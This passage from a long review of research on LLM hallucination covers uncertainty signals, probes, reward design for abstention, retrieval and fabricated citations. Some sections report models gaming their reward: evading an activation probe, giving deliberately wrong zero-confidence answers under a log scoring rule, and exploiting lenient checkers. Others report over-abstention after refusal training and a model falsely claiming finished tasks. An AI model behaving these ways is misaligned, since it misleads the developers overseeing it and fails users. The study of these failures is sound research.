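The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, however they were worded, and about 2.3 (ln 10) if all ten meant different things. A system that abstains when the entropy is above 0.5 would abstain here, even though the most common answer is right.

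Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without clustering. The clustering sometimes fails. A model asked when a broadcaster's digital service was launched answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate clusters and so wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

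Long answers are harder to check, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but the test had only 150 claims, all written by GPT-4, about 21 people. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking an answer with 50 claims would require 150 extra answers even with one question per claim.

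### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations at the last token of each answer, and label each answer right or wrong. They then train the classifier to predict the label. The trained probe can score a new answer with little extra computation and no repeated sampling. Unlike the other methods, it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled examples.

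Probes often lose accuracy when tested on questions from a different set than the one they were trained on. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a simple probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) later got better results in *Too Consistent to Detect*, where they trained probes on trivia and tested them on science questions, and vice versa. On wrong answers that varied between attempts, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.92, nearly as high as for probes trained and tested on the same set.

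Changing the instructions affects a probe's performance less than changing the subject. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on answers given under one style of prompt, such as an appeal to be truthful, and tested them on answers given under others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' performance fell by less than five percentage points.

### Familiar names

A probe shows that activations contain information about errors, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found evidence that it does. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, to find components that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. Strengthening or weakening these components could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details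 about ones it didn't.

The components came from a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, a developer teaching a model to abstain does not have to build its ability to recognize what is familiar from scratch.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The full analysis is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works as follows:

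1. A pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default, whatever the question.
2. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features that stand for known entities.
3. Those features suppress the default pathway, and the model answers.
4. An unfamiliar name, such as "Michael Batkin", does not activate them, so the model declines.

To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, and Claude fairly consistently made up the claim that Michael Batkin plays chess.

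The same thing can happen without intervention. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name may still suppress the default pathway, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Recognising a name is only rough evidence of knowing a particular fact about the person. Kalai's name appears on many research papers, so a model could easily recognise it without having learned his birthday. The mechanism would also explain why, in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones.

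This is the most concrete account so far of how a fabrication begins, but it rests on detailed study of a few prompts in one model. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to interpret each prompt. Larger models may rely on more specific signals than the familiarity of a name.

### How good a signal has to be

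An AUROC of 0.79 sounds respectable, but it leaves a model far from safe. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that the confidence scores of its right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. The table shows the share of questions the model could answer while keeping its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, to 5% or 1%:

| AUROC | Coverage at a selective risk of 5% | Coverage at a selective risk of 1% |
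|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 35% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 68% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 53% |

At a risk of 1%, the model could answer almost no questions with the average signal from the *Nature* experiments, but between a quarter and a half of them with the best recent probes, which would be useful for some purposes.

The calculation optimistically assumes that wrong answers become steadily rarer as confidence rises. If 2 of every 100 answers are errors that look exactly like right answers, no threshold can reduce the selective risk below 2/82, or about 2.4%.

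### Errors made with confidence

Several studies have found errors of this kind. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced semantic entropy, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which he and his co-authors call confabulations. Kim and colleagues use that term in a different sense.

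Tan and colleagues measured the problem directly. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions:

| Signal | Errors that vary between attempts | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
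| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary from one answer to the next and the worst at detecting self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time. It often does worse than chance on self-consistent errors because the model gives some right answers less consistently. Probes do better on these errors, although Tan and colleagues made the task easier by training separate probes on them. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might miss more of the self-consistent ones.

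The share of errors that are confident depends heavily on what researchers count. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then reworded the prompt in natural ways. Gemma 2 9B, for example, correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" when the prompt asked for fully correct information. After the rewording, the models got 3% to 14% of these questions wrong. Between 9% and 43% of those errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty, which was token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

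Chance doesn't explain these cases, since the confident errors recurred across different prompts much more often than other errors did. They were as common in a 27-billion-parameter model as in a 9-billion one. But they are a small share of all answers. If a model errs on 10% of the questions it can answer, and 40% of those errors are confident, it is confidently wrong on 4% of them. The study also doesn't cover questions the model could never answer, where most fabrication happens.

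*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines errors by post-trained models. More than 68% of the errors in one class persisted when the model answered ten more times. When models gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, agreement among repeated answers was barely better than chance at telling right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B.

Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on uncertainty on models that were invited to say "I don't know". The detectors missed far more errors that a different wording of the question would have corrected than errors that were confident under every variation. The correctable errors made up 64% of the total, and the detectors missed an average of 36% of them, or about 23% of all errors. Errors that were confident under every variation made up 4% of the total, and the detectors missed an average of about half of them,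 or about 2% of all errors.

### Reasoning models

Most of these studies used models that answer immediately. Models that reason at length first could be better at detecting their own uncertainty, because they can consider alternatives. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off. Each model's parameters are the same in both modes, so any difference between modes must come from the reasoning.

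Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general questions, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would agree. With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without.

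Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when a model reasons. Token probability is even less dependable. In the smaller model, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower probabilities when it was on. A developer who set a confidence threshold in one mode and used it in the other would tend to withhold right answers and release wrong ones.

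But reasoning made errors much rarer. The share of questions on which the model got fewer than half of its attempts right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user would be better off with reasoning on, even though the remaining errors are harder to detect. The errors were mostly failures to solve a problem rather than invented facts, and it is uncertain whether guesses at an unknown birthday would also converge after more reasoning.

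Althoubi also cites Ding's earlier study of GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. Even when more than 80% of the model's attempts agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Accuracy fell when Ding shuffled the options, so part of the agreement came from their position. With only four options, wrong answers also agree by chance far more often than on an open question.

### What can still catch a confident error

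One reply to the objection is that many confident errors are not fabrications. A model that has learned a popular misconception should repeat it every time, whereas an invented birthday should vary from one answer to the next, because nothing in the training data favours one date. Checking whether repeated answers agree is therefore a better test for fabrication than for error in general.

This reply works for arbitrary facts but not for partly predictable ones. Asked for the nationality of an unknown woman called Giulia Rossi, a model might say "Italian" ten times out of ten, giving a semantic entropy of zero. If it presents this as a fact about her and not as a guess from her name, it has still fabricated the answer.

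Associations can also be strong enough to override information in the question. Hu and colleagues asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many recommended walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking. On 500 everyday questions with traps like this, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues did not measure confidence, but a dominant association is a likely reason for a model to repeat the same wrong answer.

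Another reply is that some sign of uncertainty usually remains inside the model. In *The Alignment Paradox*, a model that gave its first choice at least 95% probability still spread the rest over other tokens, and the pattern of that spread had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen-8B. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) recommends tracking token probabilities throughout an answer, because a model that commits early to a wrong line of reasoning will reach the same answer each time. Kim and colleagues found that detectors that read internal states caught persistent errors better than those that relied on wording or agreement. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on more confident errors, which improved its results on such errors by 1 to 5 percentage points over other methods.

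These gains are modest. Tan and colleagues got larger ones by consulting a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They therefore had another model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined that probe's score with the score from the original model's probe. When the probes were tested on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

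The second model helped most when it was large. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave the first model's activations no weight. The improvement then came entirely from the larger model's knowledge, so it is closer to an outside check on the answer than to a model detecting what it does not know.

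## Training a model to abstain

A signal of uncertainty prevents fabrication only if the model acts on it, and post-training largely determines whether it does. The same methods can teach a model to abstain or to make things up, depending on which examples and rewards the developer chooses.

### How fine-tuning can teach fabrication

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on questions paired with good answers. This can make the model less accurate if some answers contain facts it never learned in pretraining. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of familiar and new facts. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Each example with a new fact probably also teaches the model to give a specific answer when nothing in its parameters supports one, and this habit affects far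 more questions than the fact does.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *TruthRL* with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. Without documents to consult, the original model abstained on about 15% of the questions. After fine-tuning on correct answers, it never abstained. Its wrong answers rose from 53% of all questions to 75%, and its right answers fell from 32% to 25%.

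Refusal-aware fine-tuning tries to avoid this by teaching the model to say "I don't know" where it lacks the answer. Wei and colleagues tested a version of a method called R-Tuning, which works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the answers is right, the question counts as unknown.
3. The developer replaces the correct answer to each unknown question with "I don't know".
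4. The model trains on the whole set.

This reduced wrong answers to 34%, but right answers fell to 20%. One weakness is that a single lucky guess is enough to make a question count as known. If a model spread its guesses for a birthday evenly over 365 dates, it would guess the right one at least once in 256 attempts about half the time. Training would then teach it to give a date for about half of the birthdays it doesn't know.

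The model also began to abstain on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83% and abstained on fewer than 1%. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it solved 2% and abstained on 91%. The training had evidently taught it to say "I don't know" more than to recognise when it did not know.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. Wei and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares the rewards within that group:

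advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

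Suppose a model tries a question ten times and gets it right twice, gets it wrong six times and abstains twice. The group mean is −0.6 under the right-or-wrong reward and −0.4 under the three-valued one, and the standard deviation happens to be 0.8 under both:

| Response | Number | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +2.00 | +1.75 |
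| Abstention | 2 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Wrong | 6 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

A model that is guessing can control whether it answers but not whether its answer is right. Under the right-or-wrong reward, its eight answers have an average advantage of +0.125 and its abstentions −0.5, so training pushes it to answer. Under the three-valued reward, the answers average −0.125 and the abstentions +0.5, so training pushes it to abstain.

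If the model had been right six times and wrong twice, abstaining would have had an advantage of about −0.5 under the three-valued reward, so training would have discouraged it. The reward favours answering when the model is right more than half the time, which is the same threshold as in a test that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues saw this pattern during training. With the right-or-wrong reward, abstention quickly dropped to nearly zero. With the three-valued reward, it rose on questions where the model produced only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell overall on questions where at least one attempt was right. They oversimplify when they describe every group with a right answer as discouraging abstention. In the example above, two of the ten attempts are right, and the reward still encourages abstaining.

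One limitation is that the model learns nothing from a question if all ten attempts are wrong, because they all get the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. It can learn to abstain only if it already does so occasionally. A developer who has fine-tuned away all the model's abstentions will find it much harder to bring them back.

### What the three-valued reward achieved

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's averages on the four sets of questions, as percentages of all questions. Abstentions are the remainder after right and wrong answers.

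| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model answered without documents, training with the three-valued reward reduced its errors by more than 60% and its right answers by only about one per hundred questions. The model trained with R-Tuning abstained about as often but gave far fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so reinforcement learning was a much better way to train the model to decline the right questions.

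The loss of right answers is larger compared with the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. Without documents, that model got 5.7 more questions per hundred right and 42.8 more wrong, so the three-valued reward lost one right answer for every seven or eight errors it prevented. With documents, it lost one for every four. Results for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, were similar, at one for every six without documents and one for every three or four with them.

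Even so, the trained Llama model fabricated often. About 40% of the answers it gave without documents were wrong, down from 62% for the original model. These are small models, and a reward with a 50% threshold only requires them to be right more often than not. The experiment does show that the reward strongly affects fabrication.

### How much to reward an abstention

Changing the reward for abstaining changes the threshold. If abstaining earns a points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

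p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of a and tested it on CRAG with documents. The table adds the implied thresholds and the score per 100 questions under two penalties for wrong answers:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
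| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that a positive reward makes the model abstain too often. That is true under their score, which subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer. For a user who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, the matching penalty is 3 points, and the model trained with a reward of half a point for abstaining scores best.

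The extra abstentions also look reasonable. When the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, the model abstained on about ten more questions per hundred, and judging by the change in the totals, it would have got about 63% of them right. The model should abstain on such questions at a 75% threshold but not at a 50% one. However, it was still overconfident, because 24% of the answers it did give were wrong. That share should have been much lower if every answer had been at least 75% likely to be right and many had been nearly certain.

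### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer every question and reward it for giving an accurate level of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

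R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty gives the best expected result. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

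p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 points on average if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. It can raise its average above 0.09 only by finding an answer that is more likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honesty.

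Some proper scoring rules are unsafe to use in training. A logarithmic rule, like the Brier score, rewards honest confidence, but its penalties are larger. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that honestly states 30% confidence would score about −0.31 points on average, while one that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states zero confidence would score exactly 0. Below a confidence of roughly 65%, the deliberately wrong answer scores better on average than an honest attempt.

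Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a toy task in which the model predicts the next "arm". When trained with the logarithmic rule, the model learned to name a nonexistent arm with zero confidence on nearly every question, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. When trained with the Brier score, it kept making real predictions, got 34.4% right, and had an average calibration gap of only two percentage points. A developer who looked only at calibration would therefore have chosen the first model.

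A model that states its confidence still gives doubtful answers, so software has to withhold them. This lets each user choose a different confidence threshold without retraining the model.

### Following a stated threshold

A model could also learn to decide when to abstain. The natural reward is the score that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. The developer varies t during training and states it in the prompt.

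The threshold score is closely related to RLCR. If it is multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Suppose the model answers when its confidence q is above t and abstains otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one scores −q²/2, which are exactly half the RLCR rewards. Training with RLCR's Brier score therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

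*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two ways of meeting different thresholds. One uses the model's stated confidence, and the other uses the critic, a component of some reinforcement learning methods that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the errors of models trained in these ways fell quickly as the threshold rose. Errors fell more slowly for leading commercial models and a Qwen3 model with ordinary training.

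At a threshold of 0, where the model should answer every problem, it was as accurate as a model trained only to answer correctly, so the method did not make it worse at mathematics. At a threshold of 1, it made no errors, but a model can achieve this by abstaining on every problem. The useful evidence comes from thresholds between 0 and 1. Wrong answers in mathematics are mostly mistakes in reasoning, so the experiment is weaker evidence about invented names and dates.

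Putting the threshold directly in the prompt proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that did this, Explicit Risk Thresholding, whose researchers reported that the model failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds. One possible reason is that the threshold changes what the model should do on only a few questions. At almost any threshold, the model should answer a question it always gets right and abstain on one it always gets wrong. The threshold matters for questions it gets right only some of the time. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, for example, it should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

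The 2026 paper proposes a method, RLEC, that trains a model to adjust its decision to the stated target without a separate rule for converting confidence into abstention. If RLEC works on ordinary factual questions, it would remove a limitation of the three-valued reward, which trains the model to take the same level of risk for every user.

Developers can also instruct a model to abstain instead of training it to. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a prompt that states the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, asks for a confidence level, and encourages humility and truthfulness. This takes far fewer resources than training, but it depends on how well the model follows instructions. Hintsanen told three OpenAI models to abstain when they had no evidence, then asked them 100 questions without supplying any documents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, while the older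 GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

### Rewards for long answers

The reward for a long answer has to come from something that can judge many claims at once. One option is to retrieve documents and have a language model check the answer against them. In 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed an all-or-nothing reward of this kind, in which the model gets no reward if any claim is false.

A reward for factual claims can easily make answers shorter. Suppose a model could make ten claims about a scientist, and is 99% sure of eight of them and 60% sure of the other two. The table compares three rewards, assuming that errors are independent:

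| Answer | Expected share of claims that are right | Chance that every claim is right | Expected total with +1 per right claim and −3 per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 91% | 33% | 6.5 |
| The eight surer claims | 99% | 92% | 7.7 |
| One of the surer claims | 99% | 99% | 1.0 |

All three rewards discourage the two doubtful claims. But if the reward is the share of claims that are right, the model gains nothing by making eight claims instead of one, and an all-or-nothing reward favours making only one. Adding up points for each claim solves this, but it also lets the model earn points by padding its answer with obvious facts.

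None of these rewards prevents vagueness either. "She was born in the nineteenth century" is less likely to be wrong than an exact date and gets the same reward. A developer therefore needs a separate reward for answering in useful detail. It also helps to limit how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, as the training objective in *TruthRL* does.

Rewards can also come from a probe on the model's activations, an approach the interpretability company Goodfire took in 2026. Running a probe takes far fewer resources than searching for documents, which matters because reinforcement learning requires judging an enormous number of answers. The risk is that the model learns to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects fabrications. The developer would then lose a good detector, and the model would look more honest than it is. Running the probe on a frozen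 copy of the original model would make this harder, although the trained model could still learn wordings that cause the probe to miss fabrications.

### Gaming the checker

Any checker that misses fabrications makes guessing more attractive. Suppose it always accepts right answers but also accepts a share m of the wrong ones. Under the three-valued reward, answering pays when

p + (1 − p)m > 1/2

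If the checker misses 20% of wrong answers, the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%. If it misses half of them, guessing always pays.

The average miss rate may also understate the problem, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. If the checker too readily accepts claims that cite a real paper, for example, the model will tend to add such citations whether or not the papers support its claims. The miss rate then rises during training, and the developer will not detect the rise if they measure it with the same checker.

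Wei and colleagues checked whether the improvement depended on the grader by having three language models from different companies grade the CRAG answers. The trained model's error rate was between 18.2% and 20.2% with all three, compared with 42.9% to 45.3% for the original model, so the improvement was not due to one grader. However, short factual answers are the easiest to grade because the grader can compare them with an answer key. A similar check on long answers, ideally graded by people, would be more informative.

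### Excessive refusal

A model can abstain at the right overall rate but on the wrong questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) tests for this in a system that answers from retrieved documents. For each question on which the model sometimes said "I don't know", it records how often the model's other attempts were right. On many of these questions the model was usually wrong, but on some it was right more than half the time, and on a few nearly always.

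The model also made the opposite mistake, giving many wrong answers with a confidence above 80%. Its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average. CalibraRL therefore penalises the gap between confidence and correctness, and adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how well the model answers each question.

It is uncertain how much this adjustment adds. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which abstaining earned a full point on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the average net score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model learned. An adjustment based on fresh attempts would avoid this problem.

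### Whether abstention carries over to other subjects

The three-valued reward carried over to other datasets much better than R-Tuning did. After training on CRAG alone, the Llama model made far fewer errors on all three other factual datasets. It also did not learn to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, its abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, while its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. It solved 84.6% of the problems, slightly more than the original model.

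The trained model also improved on questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. These questions encourage guessing because a blind guess is right about half the time. The original model got 39.8% of them wrong, and the trained model got 16.5% wrong. Abstentions rose by only about four percentage points, so most of the improvement came from additional right answers.

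All these tests have short answers that are clearly right or wrong. Much of what people ask for is less clear-cut, and a model can be good at declining trivia questions but still overstate what it knows elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from an exercise with expert teams that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", sometimes overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was. Such judgements have no answer key, so designing a reward for them is much harder.

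### The trade-off in Claude

Abstention can also decline from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57 (57 on Artificial Analysis's scale) was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's.

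Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in the Fable versions. The newer model's additional right and wrong answers cancelled out when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, so a user who wants answers only when the model is 90% sure is worse off with the newer model.

The older model was not especially cautious either. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one. Anthropic has used the net score in its own evaluations, and a developer that relies on that score has no reason to prefer Mythos 5's behaviour to Mythos 5.1's. The scoring may not have caused the change, however, since a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

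Mythos 5.1 also fabricated less in other ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, it was less likely than earlier models to misreport the contents of files and messages, or to claim it had finished a task when it had not. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to, which is lying rather than fabrication. These behaviours can evidently change independently, so a developer has to train and test for each of them.

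Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Fable 5.2's results on the revised AA-Omniscience cannot show whether it abstains more readily than Fable 5.1, because the questions have changed.

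## Looking facts up and checking answers

A model that abstains avoids making something up but leaves the user without an answer. If someone has written the fact down, a system can look it up instead, or check a draft answer against sources before showing it to the user.

### How retrieval and search work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a developer connects a model to a collection of documents, such as court decisions or a company's manuals. The process has four steps:

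1. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them by wording, meaning or both.
2. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from them, often with citations.

A search agent makes more of the decisions itself. The model writes a query, reads the results, searches again if something is missing, and then writes its answer. "Deep research" products write long reports by dividing this work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source systems in which searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

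Giving a model the right document helps a great deal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, asked models for biographies of little-known people and supplied each person's Wikipedia page. With the page, the small model Qwen3 4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But the experiment didn't test searching for the right document, which is often the hardest part.

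### Where fabrication gets back in

If the search finds nothing useful, the model has only its memory to rely on and may guess. In Hintsanen's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo often guessed even when told to abstain.

A search can also return the wrong document, such as a page about someone else with the same name. In law, a decision may be real and relevant but come from another state, or a higher court may have overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a legal claim needs a source with authority in the right place, at the right date and in the right court. It is hard to say how often wrong documents cause errors. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the original Llama model gave about as many wrong answers with retrieved documents as without them. Either many of the documents were unhelpful or the model misread them.

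Hirsch and colleagues measured misreading more directly. They used a language model to compare sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had received. A sentence failed if the material did not support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete:

| Task | System | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one web page | MS-Agent | 0.9% |
| Summarising one web page | TrajectoryKit | 14.9% |
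| Summarising all the results of a search | AI-Q | 62.0% |
| Writing research notes | AI-Q | 70.8% |
| Writing the final report | AI-Q | 30.9% |

Agents made far fewer mistakes when they summarised a single page than when they combined several. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in the final reports. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are rough, because the study covers only 20 research tasks and its automatic verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

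The share of claims supported by their citations rose about five percentage points when the researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes.

Language models can also invent citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so they probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

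Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode cited an average of 113 web addresses per question, and about 13% of them were apparently made up. OpenAI's deep research mode cited 41, with 3.5% made up. Four other OpenAI models with search apparently made up every dead address they cited, possibly because they composed addresses instead of copying them from search results.

Dead links are easy to detect. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%, although in a separate count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented. The tool worked much less well with the smaller GPT-5 nano, which kept repeating addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

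A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions with search, it made this error much more often than it gave a bad reference.

### What happened with legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools were among the first to promise that retrieval would solve the problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested this and similar claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study whose plan they registered in advance. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without such tools. These figures include answers that were wrong or misused a real source, so they are not rates of invented cases.

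Those products are more than two years old, but their advertising is still ambitious. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes LexisNexis's promise that its AI can survey the laws of all fifty US states "in minutes". It also reports that the invented citations that had reached courts came mostly from consumer chatbots, not specialised legal tools.

The specialised tools have since caused trouble too. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The paper also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

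Models do much better when someone else has chosen the documents. In Artificial Analysis' legal test, which works this way, OpenAI's best model rarely made up anything material. Finding the right legal authority and knowing whether it still applies may therefore now be the harder problem. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

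### Checking a draft claim by claim

A system can also do its research after the model has written a draft. Gao, Dai and colleagues built an early system of this kind, RARR, in 2023. Like the tests of long answers, it splits the draft into claims and searches for evidence about each one. It then keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and deletes or marks those it found no evidence for.

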